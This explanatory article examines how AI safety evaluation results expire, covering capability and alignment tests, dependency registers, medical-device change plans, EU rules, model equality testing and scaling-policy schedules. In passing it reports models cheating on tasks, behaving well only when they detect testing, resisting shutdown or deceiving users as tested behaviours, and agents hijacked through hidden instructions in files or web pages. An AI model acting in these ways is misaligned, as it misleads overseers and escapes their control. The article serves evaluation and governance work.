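# How long AI safety evaluation results stay valid, and how to tell when they have expired

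## What a safety evaluation claims, and how the claim goes out of date

A safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause serious harm, or tends to. Developers, government institutes and outside specialists run these tests mostly on large general-purpose models, often in the weeks or days before a release. The results stay in use for much longer. Companies rely on them to decide who may use a model and with what protections, regulators accept them as evidence, and other firms build products on the assumption that they still hold. Meanwhile the model, the software around it and the people using it all change. At some point a result expires, meaning that it no longer supports the claim people base on it, but nothing in the result shows when this happens.

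### Two kinds of test and the decisions that rest on them

The usual division between dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment evaluations comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a weapon. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users, resists shutdown, or shares dangerous knowledge with malicious users who ask for it.

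The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practice, describes three ways testers measure capability. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that developers have already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, they infer that it adds no risk. A bottleneck assessment tests for one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe novices lack and would need to carry out a real attack. In a threat simulation, novices work through a mock version of the attack with and without the model, and the testers compare how often they succeed.

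Alignment is harder to test, because the model has to behave well across a very wide range of situations. A test answer that expresses no objection to shutdown gives little evidence of what the model would do with a real chance to prevent one. Partly for this reason, much depends on the capability result. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm if misused or misaligned. Only models above that level need strong proof of good behaviour, and they also need strong controls on misuse.

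Real releases follow this logic fairly closely. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The law also relies on such assessments. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says developers should carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model that poses systemic risks, and again before a significant update.

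### What the result claims

Almost every safety result has the form "model M, under deployment conditions D, fails at a rate below r." Failure means the event the testers fear, so for a dangerous capability it means that the model succeeds at the dangerous task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives two failure rates for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in its report of 18 November 2026. A single attempt to extract help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks.

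Deployment conditions are everything around the model when it is in use: instructions, tools, memory, computing budget, safeguards, users and attackers. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for tying test evidence to decisions, in which the thing tested is a "configured system" made up of the model and most of these conditions. On this view, a score for the model alone is weak evidence about a customer-service agent that uses it and can issue refunds.

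Testers also need to be careful about the failure rate, because they estimate it from a sample. Suppose a model passes 300 independent trials in a row. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would do this about 5% of the time, since 0.99 to the power 300 is roughly 0.05. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1% at the usual 95% confidence, but no stronger claim.

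Claims based on safety evaluations usually lack a date. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) distinguishes a dated observation (this model, queried in this month, scored 68%) from the present-tense generalisation people draw from it (language models score 68%). The experiment can remain sound after the generalisation has become false. Iacono checked 40 studies that appeared in the year to July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication, and 35 of the 40 included a model family that already had a public successor. Iacono picked the studies by hand for variety, so the figures don't describe the literature as a whole.

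Applying a result to a later date is an inference that needs its own support. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists what must match unless separate evidence bridges the difference: the object tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Developers routinely make such inferences. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because Fable 5 had already received that rating and Opus 5 was no more capable overall.

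How much change a result can survive depends on the decision it supports as well as on the change. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes taking decision D only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D), where Conf is the confidence that evidence E warrants and τ is a threshold that rises with the stakes. (D here is a decision, not the deployment conditions above.) Under this rule, a result expires when confidence no longer exceeds the threshold. If a use can tolerate a failure rate of 5%, a measured rate of 0.1% leaves room for considerable change, while a measured rate of 4% leaves almost none.

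### Five ways the claim expires

Most obviously, a result can go out of date when someone alters or replaces the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four commercial models for bias in investment decisions in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. The providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. This was a fairness audit, but results from tests for catastrophic harm can go out of date in the same way. A name can also hide the change altogether, since a label like "latest" may point to a different model next month. For that reason, *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what providers disclose, gave credit for a safety evaluation only if it identified the tested model precisely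 enough to tell it from materially different versions.

The system around a model can also change while the model stays the same. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in its own chat product, the product's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A customer who uses the same model outside that product, without those instructions, cannot rely on the better result. New tools matter even more, because a model that can move money can cause harm through its actions as well as its answers.

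Users and their tasks also change, which can make a safety claim false. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of hostile ones. If 1% of requests in the test are hostile, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.15%, and the claim "below 0.2%" is true. If hostile requests grow to 10% of the traffic, the rate rises to 0.59%, about three times the claimed limit, even though the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed) and its response to every request are the same.

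A result can also go out of date because attackers improve or because new tools and techniques appear that anyone can apply to the model. Shevlane and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that the same, unchanged model performed much better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. They also point out that a model might later gain abilities by using other, newer models as tools.

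Finally, the test may stop distinguishing between models. Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking challenges. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cybersecurity chapter in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the challenges that Anthropic ran, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all of them. These scores will stay correct, but a relative assessment needs to show which of two models is stronger, and two perfect scores cannot show that. Testers call such a test saturated. Saturation can happen fast. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

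### Expired, or wrong from the start

An expired result was correct when it was produced, but some results are wrong from the start. Repeating a flawed test reproduces the flaw, so re-testing helps in these cases only if the test itself improves. Reynolds gives the clearest example, a marking scheme that scores the observed answers wrongly, which makes the result wrong even for the original model and test date.

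Weak elicitation is a more common problem. Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give, and a tester who does too little of it will report that the model can't do something it can. An October 2024 review in Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) found that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. In the same review, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. Time pressure remains a problem, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes outside testers who in some cases get days where they used to get weeks.

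Sometimes an evaluation's measurements are sound but don't support its conclusion. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* makes this criticism of OpenAI's biology tests of its o3 model, which matched or beat the human expert baseline on most of them. OpenAI still placed its models just short of its high-risk threshold, without explaining what result would have put them over it. A result is also wrong from the start if the model behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested.

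Whether a claim was false from the start or expired later can depend on the wording of D. Suppose an evaluation concludes that GPT-3 cannot do a task, and a new prompting method later gets it to succeed. The conclusion was false all along if D said "by any method". If D said "with the methods known in 2020", the conclusion is still true, but it is no longer the claim people need.

### "Cannot" and "rarely"

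Capability claims and behaviour claims also expire for different reasons. The claim that a model cannot do something means that its best performance, across every prompt, tool and budget that someone might apply, stays below the danger level. If the model doesn't change, that maximum can only rise as people discover new methods, and one success is enough to disprove the claim. A change in the mix of ordinary users hardly matters, because a model that lacks an ability lacks it for everyone.

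"The model rarely does this" is a claim about an average over the situations in which the model is used, so one failure does not refute it. The average can rise or fall whenever the instructions, the users or the training change, even if nobody thought the change was relevant to safety.

Commercial pressure also affects the two claims differently, because developers try to reduce bad behaviour but increase capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this issue about the argument that Google DeepMind's models lack the abilities needed to undermine human control covertly. The company is trying to build many of those abilities, so the reviewers wanted the argument to include what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Findings about what the best current models cannot do may stay valid for only weeks. TIME reported that in November 2024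 available models solved 2% of FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems. A month later OpenAI announced o3, which scored 25.2%.

Iacono's proposed classification fits this pattern. Iacono rates claims about what a model can or cannot do as most sensitive to a major successor model, and claims about refusals or tool use as most sensitive to changes in the product, the access route or the provider's policy. Iacono has not tested whether the scheme predicts when claims expire.

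### Drift and structural breaks

Statisticians use the terms "drift" and "structural break" for changes that can make old data out of date. Drift is gradual change in a measured quantity or in the process that produces it. A structural break is a lasting, usually abrupt change in that process, after which a model fitted to the older data is misleading.

A small regression shows why the difference matters. Let y be the best score that any AI model has reached on some dangerous task, and t the number of months since testing began:

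y = a + b·t + noise

Suppose that a = 20 and b = 1 for the first 24 months. The score rises by one point a month, and because the coefficients a and b stay constant, anyone can extend the line. If 70 is the danger level, the line reaches it in month 50, and a cautious developer might schedule a new evaluation for month 44.

If both coefficients change at month 24, to a = −28 and b = 3, the score doesn't jump, because both lines pass through 44 that month. By month 36, the old line predicts 56, but the real score is 80. The score passed the danger level around month 33, so the evaluation scheduled for month 44 comes about 11 months late. A longer record from before the break would not have helped, because it would only have made the estimate of the old slope more precise.

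Economists began studying breaks because their forecasts kept failing in this way. An equation for inflation or output could fit decades of data and then miss badly after an oil shock or a change of policy, because the event had changed the coefficients. The econometrician David Hendry argued that unstable coefficients were a frequent cause of forecast failure and that modellers should check for them routinely. Economists now have a family of tests for this.

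### Four views of when a result should expire

People who work on AI evaluation disagree about when a result should expire. Some think a result holds until something it depends on changes, such as the model, its tools or its safeguards. Others think every result should expire after a set time, or a set amount of progress in AI, even if no one has noticed a change. A third group would monitor the running system statistically and use an alarm as the re-test trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance that requires a new evaluation. Sceptics of all three approaches argue that the most serious changes cannot be predicted or detected, so no trigger deserves much trust.

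Much of the disagreement is about facts. If a model's measured behaviour often changes while its name stays the same, waiting for an announced change is not enough. If a model becomes more dangerous as attackers and tools improve, a result can expire even though the model hasn't changed. Fixed expiry dates work only if AI progress is regular enough to forecast, and monitoring works only if dangerous changes produce detectable signs before they do harm. It also matters which triggers for retesting would have caught the failures already on record, and how much the extra testing would have cost.

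## The view that a result holds until something it depends on changes

If someone runs the same model weights a year later with the same instructions, tools and settings, each prompt will produce essentially the same range of answers with the same probabilities. The failure rate in a safety claim depends on the model and the deployment conditions, not on the date. On this view, old results become wrong because something specific has changed, so evaluators should track such changes instead of using a result's age as a rough substitute.

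The other argument for this view is that evaluations take time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable allowance for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. A developer that edits its product every week could never finish if each edit meant repeating every evaluation. The chapter does not require developers to repeat assessments that still fit the model's risks. Skipping unaffected tests also gives testers more time for the ones that a change has undermined.

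The argument is reliable only to the extent that D covers everything the result depends on, including attackers' methods as well as the files a developer controls.

Applying this view starts with version pinning, which means recording the exact configuration and keeping it fixed. For a downloadable model, a tester can record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if any number in the file changes. For a model that customers reach over the internet, the nearest equivalent is a dated name such as "gpt-4-0613" rather than "gpt-4", and the customer has to trust the provider's label. The tester also needs to pin the system prompt (the product's standing instructions), the tools and the sampling settings.

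Published results often lack the information needed to apply this view. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. The same model could also appear under several names. These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, not just safety tests, but a reader who doesn't know which configuration produced a score can't tell whether that configuration has since changed.

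### The Evidence Validity Register

As part of R-BED, Srivastava proposes a register for deciding which evidence a change undermines. Each record contains a claim, pointers to the test and logs behind it, and pins for the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, controls and monitoring. The evaluator adds the operating conditions, the date, an owner and the uncertainty. The record also specifies what would invalidate the evidence, what reassessment would then be needed, and which authorisation relies on the evidence.

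The evaluator then declares which components the result depends on and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When someone changes a component, they log what changed and whether the change was a patch, minor or major. The two ratings together give the default effect on the record:

| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Re-test | Invalid |
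| Relevant | No effect | Review | Re-test |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Re-test" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until the test has run again, although it can support an existing authorisation up to a stated deadline. Invalid evidence supports nothing, so its claim goes back to "unresolved", and whoever authorised the system has to reconsider the authorisation if it relied on that evidence.

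The obvious way to game this is to declare no dependencies, so Srivastava sends any record that has none for re-testing after any change larger than a patch. Srivastava also sets time limits that apply even if nothing changes. Every record has a review-by date, some have a hard expiry date, and no authorisation may outlast the hard expiry of evidence it depends on.

Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds and has four records of safety evidence. A major model update invalidates the record showing that the agent can't exceed its refund limit. It also means that a second record needs re-testing and a third needs review, while the fourth is unaffected. A patch to the system prompt affects none of them. The example shows that the rules produce a definite result for each record, but nobody has tested whether those results are good, and Srivastava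 chose the dependency ratings to reproduce an existing table.

The scheme also has no rule for small changes that add up. Suppose a claim allows a failure rate of 2%, the measured rate is 1%, and each of eight patches adds 0.15 percentage points. If the record rates the patched component as merely relevant, no patch triggers anything, but the failure rate still rises to 2.2%. Srivastava acknowledges the gap and leaves each organisation to set its own limit on cumulative change.

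### How to decide what a result depends on

Everything in the register follows from the declared dependencies, and the judgement about which ones to declare can be wrong. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. That fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green as well as it fits the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue if first examined later. The observations can't determine which description to extend to the next emerald.

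Test results have the same problem. Three hundred refusals without a web browser fit both "this model refuses" and "this model refuses unless it has a web browser". More refusals without a browser won't show which description is right. An evaluator has to vary the suspected condition, test in the new setting, or draw on background knowledge about which conditions tend to matter. Reynolds uses "projectibility" for the question of whether there is enough support for extending a result from the observed cases to a stated set of new ones.

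When a model or product changes, Reynolds would reopen only the inferences whose object, conditions or assumptions the update affects. Task definitions, reference answers, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow usually remain valid. Claims about what the model produces need new evidence if the build has changed materially. Reynolds gives the example of an invented law firm that checks an AI research assistant on 200 requests. After lawyers review the drafts, one of the 200 memos still has a serious defect, which supports a claim that the rate of serious defects after review is below 3%. The same claim is unresolved for a later model build. The firm can keep its procedure for selecting requests and preparing lists of the legal authorities each memo should cite, but it has to produce and review new memos.

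Aviation has a stricter version of this view. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, a standard for qualifying the software tools that engineers use in aircraft certification. If a tool, its requirements and its operating environment all stay the same, its qualification carries over. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. If the tool changes, the applicant must analyze which of the earlier evidence is still valid and then requalify the tool.

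Under DO-330, a change matters if it alters the relationship between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives, whatever its apparent size. The old qualification does not carry over until the applicant demonstrates that it does. Both points differ from the register's defaults, under which size counts and a small enough change to a component has no effect.

The aviation approach is harder to apply to AI models because it depends on tracing the effects of a change. In conventional software, engineers can trace a changed piece of code back to the requirement it serves, but they can't do this in a neural network. Zietsman quotes European aviation researchers who found that the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning is "statistical rather than deterministic". An impact analysis can show that a model has changed, but not reliably which behaviours the change affected.

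### A coding agent gets a browser

Suppose a company uses a coding agent that edits files and runs programs in an isolated sandbox. The company then gives the agent a web browser and revises the system prompt's rules on which requests to refuse. The browser counts as a major change because it lets the agent read text written by strangers and send information out. The prompt revision counts as minor. The dependency ratings below are invented, but the effects come from the register's default table. If both changes affect the same evidence, the stronger effect applies.

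| Evidence | Dependence on tools | Dependence on system prompt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on malware design, put to the model without tools or system prompt | None | None | No effect |
| Attempts to break into test servers using every available tool | Critical | Peripheral | Invalid |
| Attempts to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in files | Critical | Relevant | Invalid |
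| Refusal of direct requests for malicious code | Peripheral | Critical | Re-test |
| A permission check outside the model that blocks edits to live code | Relevant | None | Re-test |
| Human reviewers' ability to spot bugs planted in the agent's work | Peripheral | Relevant | Review |

The company reruns four tests, asks someone to reconsider the human-review evidence, and does not repeat the malware questions. It can reuse the test servers and scoring rules, but the hijacking test needs new material because hidden instructions can now arrive on web pages as well as in files.

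Even the unaffected result has become less useful. It still shows what the model knows without tools, but users now have an agent that can look up what the model doesn't know. If the company used those questions to argue that the whole agent couldn't help write malware, that argument no longer holds.

Suppose the prompt revision was a single sentence telling the agent to assume that every user is an authorised security tester. Its length would make it a patch. Under the register, the refusal evidence would go to a person for review, and the hijacking evidence would be unaffected because the prompt is rated as only relevant to it. Under the aviation test, the refusal evidence would need renewing however short the sentence was, because the sentence changes what a refusal test is supposed to establish. Classifying a change by its likely effect on the claim would fix this case, but only if someone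 can predict the effect.

### Changes approved in advance for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already runs a system of this kind for medical devices. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after it reaches the market, more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning had FDA clearance or authorisation by June 2026, and manufacturers generally lock the model once a device is approved. Locking the model keeps the evidence matched to the product but delays improvements.

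Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises a manufacturer's planned changes as part of the original marketing application, so the manufacturer can make them later without a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The FDA first raised the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

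According to the white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan has three parts: the manufacturer's description of the planned modifications, a protocol with acceptance criteria for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The acceptance criteria matter most here because they set what counts as a safe update before anyone has seen the updated model's results.

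*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports an update to Fibresolve under such a plan. The software helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share without the disease that it correctly clears). The developers kept the patients in the final test separate from those in the training data, and checked that the new version did no worse than the old one in particular groups of patients. Reusing the original targets limits the accumulation problem, because after enough small declines a new version would miss them.

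Most manufacturers don't use these plans yet. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a review of 168 devices that the agency cleared or approved in 2024, found plans for 28 of them, or 16.7%.

A plan like this would be harder to write for a general-purpose model. Fibresolve does one task, and doctors can check its answers against a diagnosis. A developer who retrains a general-purpose model to write better code may also make it better at breaking into computers, so the protocol would have to include checks for unintended effects. The plans also don't deal with changes outside the device. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture gradual declines in performance, because they aren't reportable events.

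### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The European code applies the same reasoning to whole models. A developer that has fully assessed one model can do less work on another that appears no more dangerous. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a developer training versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to the other two, most of the effort goes into Opus.

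To use the rule, the developer first needs a safe reference model. That model must either have passed a full risk assessment or have reached the market before the Commission published the chapter in 2025. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and protections, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass three comparisons with the reference, separately for each type of risk:

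- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, it scores no higher than the reference, apart from negligible error or minor gains that add no material risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or protections that would materially increase the risk.

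If a model passes, its developer doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations, give outside researchers free access for monitoring after release, or publish a summary of the model's safety report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

This relative assessment suits capabilities better than behaviour. For a model's tendency to deceive users or resist instructions, the rule requires only that the developer knows of no relevant difference, so a developer can meet it without looking for one. Another weakness is that the rule treats older models as possible references without a full assessment, so any gaps in their testing carry over to comparisons with them.

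The code comes closest to the pure view in its rules for updating safety reports. Developers must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would fail, and update the report if one of them occurs. New tools, more computing power at the time of use, further training, serious incidents and better evaluation methods can also require an update. A six-month deadline also applies to a developer's most capable models, unless their capabilities, behaviour and access to tools and resources haven't changed.

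### When outsiders can't see the change

All of these schemes need someone to report changes. A developer knows when it has replaced a model, but a customer, an outside evaluator or a regulator may see only the same name and web address. The provider could have compressed the model to save money, trained it further or added a hidden watermark to its text.

Outsiders can test for this by comparing answers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed such a test for language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted reference copy and to the service in question, then asks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. One measure of the gap is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

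MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference, z and z′ are two answers from the service, E is an average over many pairs, and k is a similarity score, such as one based on how many positions match in two answers. If both sources serve the same model, mixed pairs, with one answer from each source, are on average as similar as pairs from a single source, so the gap is zero. If pairs from the same source have an average similarity of 0.60 and mixed pairs 0.50, the gap is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.20.

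Chance alone produces some gap, so the tester needs a baseline. A common way to get one is to shuffle the labels "reference" and "service" among the answers many times and recompute the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the models differ.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried the test on known alterations, and its median detection rate was 77.4% with about ten samples per prompt. In the summer of 2024, they then checked 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

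Chauvin and colleagues, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), could later detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. They requested a single word fragment and used the probabilities that some services report for each possible next fragment. Many services don't report these probabilities, and Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that tests using text alone work poorly when a provider makes subtle changes or sends only some requests to a substitute model.

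Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model to compare against later, so they need to save a large set of its answers during the evaluation. Even then, a difference they detect may be harmless, and finding no difference covers only the prompts they tested. If an update changes behaviour on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 25 random prompts has about a 0.25% chance of including an affected prompt. A safety evaluation may be concerned with these rare prompts.

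Defenders of the view reply that secrecy is a disclosure problem and doesn't make an unchanged result less valid. The aviation rule suggests a remedy by requiring anyone who wants to keep using old evidence to show that nothing relevant has changed. Reynolds similarly argues that if a provider won't freeze a build or explain an update, the customer should authorise a narrower use, and may have to give up the use altogether. This position is consistent, but it makes many existing results unusable for anyone outside the company that produced the model.

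### Models that keep learning in use

Disclosing the configuration doesn't help if it keeps changing. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, in which a model's weights change as people use it. Developers now usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, but a model that learns in use has no frozen version for the evaluation to describe.

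The post describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates itself whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. It might learn about exploiting software flaws from security researchers with legitimate questions. It might also learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less and less often. After six months the refusal test result no longer describes the assistant, though no one has attacked it or decided to change it. In January 2026 the post's author thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models.

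A milder version of the problem arises even when the weights are fixed, because many agents keep notes between sessions. Srivastava counts memory among the components that a record should pin, so by that definition an agent changes its configuration whenever it saves a note. Treating every note as a patch avoids constant re-testing, but it brings back the problem of small changes that add up.

Defenders of this view can reply that a developer could fix the limits on learning instead of the weights. The developer could collect updates, apply them to a copy, test that copy with learning switched off, and release it only if it passes. This turns continual learning back into a series of versions. It also keeps the test answers from becoming training material, a risk the Oxford post raises about evaluating a live learner. But users have to wait for improvements, which continual learning is meant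 to avoid.

The post also suggests keeping the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, logging what the model learned, and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. Researchers don't yet have mature tools for tracking these mechanisms through training. A simpler suggestion is a drift bound, which requires a new evaluation once the model has moved more than a set distance from the evaluated version. The developer has to choose how to measure that distance. If the measure averages over ordinary prompts, a model can stay well inside the bound while it stops refusing the few requests that the original evaluation was about, so the bound needs a separate measurement on those requests.

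## The view that a result should lapse after a set time or a set amount of progress

A drift bound, like a register of dependencies, works only for changes that someone measures or records. The developer can miss relevant changes, such as when an outsider publishes a better way to prompt an old model or an undeclared component turns out to matter. If a result holds until someone logs a change, it will still be treated as valid after either event. With an expiry date, the result lapses unless someone renews it, even if nobody has logged a change.

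OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a good premise for this view. It treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use, because prompting methods and supporting software keep improving. If the gap between the measured and achievable scores widens over time, a result's age is evidence about its reliability even when the model file hasn't changed. Srivastava's register, though designed to track changes, also includes review-by dates.

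An expiry date on its own would be arbitrary, so defenders of this view tie it to a safety margin, the distance between a model's measured capability and the level judged dangerous. The model has to be far enough below that level that expected progress won't close the gap before the next test.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose testers can measure capability on a scale where it doubles at a steady rate, such as the length of the tasks that a model can complete alone. Let m be the margin in doublings and d the number of months per doubling. Capability reaches the danger level after m × d months. The developer needs part of that time to run the next test and act on the result, so the test must start within

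T = m × d − r

months, where r is the time for testing and response.

A margin of two doublings means that measured capability is a quarter of the danger level. That margin lasts 14 months if capability doubles every 7 months, and 6 months if it doubles every 3. If testing takes one month and adding safeguards takes two more, the next test must start within 11 months in the slower case and within 3 in the faster one. Growth is a little over twice as fast in the second case, but the time before the next test is almost three quarters shorter, because testing and adding safeguards still take three months.

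Measurement errors also do more harm when capability grows fast. Suppose weak elicitation made the test understate capability by half a doubling, so the real margin is 1.5 doublings. At one doubling every 3 months, capability reaches the danger level after 4.5 months. A developer who trusts the original figure starts testing in month 3 and has new safeguards ready in month 6, 1.5 months too late.

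The formula also gives the margin needed for a fixed interval, (T + r) / d doublings. With three months for testing and response, a six-month interval needs a margin of about 1.3 doublings if capability doubles every 7 months. If it doubles every 3 months, the same interval needs three doublings, so measured capability must be no more than an eighth of the danger level. A six-month rule that was cautious when a company adopted it can therefore become inadequate if capability starts doubling faster, even if the company follows the rule. How fast and how steadily capability doubles are empirical questions.

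Alignment results need a different calculation, because a model's tendency to deceive doesn't grow on a schedule and may even fall. One could estimate how often unnoticed changes overturn such results. With a made-up chance of 3% a month, a result would have an 83% chance of still holding after six months (0.97 to the power 6) and 69% after a year. A decision that needs 80% confidence could rely on it for seven months. A real expiry date would need a rate based on repeated tests.

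### Fourfold compute and three months

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, came close to this arithmetic. The company committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and also every three months. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a method that needs half the computation to produce an equally good model doubles effective compute. The three-month tests were meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), tools and similar techniques.

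Anthropic aimed for a safety margin of six times effective compute, larger than the fourfold interval between tests. Suppose a model at effective compute C scores just below the warning threshold. The danger level is then at about 6C, and the next test comes at 4C. Effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 after that test comes due, so training can continue while the testers work. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would reach 4C in 7.2 months and 6C in 9.3, leaving 2.1 months for testing and response.

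The compute trigger leads to more frequent tests when progress speeds up, but it can miss a new tool or prompting method that makes an existing model more useful. The three-month clock covers those improvements by requiring tests at fixed intervals. At tenfold growth a year, the clock would always come first. The compute trigger would matter during a large training run, when a model's compute could increase fourfold between quarterly tests.

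Anthropic's policy required it to pause training and analyse the risk if a model set off the alarm before the next level of protection was ready. If the company found that its original evaluation had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, had a similar structure but a different interval. The company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with early-warning tests that left "an adequate safety buffer". The sixfold interval was as large as Anthropic's entire margin, so a company that combined the two would have no time left to respond.

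### From test schedules to reporting schedules

Anthropic loosened its schedule after a year. In its October 2024 review, it reported finishing its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It also found that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. The new version of the policy kept the fourfold trigger and doubled the interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the new version also replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates of how further progress would affect performance on the same tasks.

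Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required staff to first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a full assessment. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute on relevant automated tests or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation improvements. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the official responsible for the policy asked for it. A full assessment was supposed to finish within about a month.

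The 2025 policy also allowed a shorter interval when a model fell just below a threshold. The responsible official could then limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite replaced this system with periodic Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report includes capability and alignment evaluations for all the company's public models, and for any internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. But no stated amount of progress triggers new tests, and Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model.

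Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds. Neither rule covers an older public model that has become more dangerous because users have found a new way to exploit it, so Anthropic does not have to publish a new analysis of that model until the next report.

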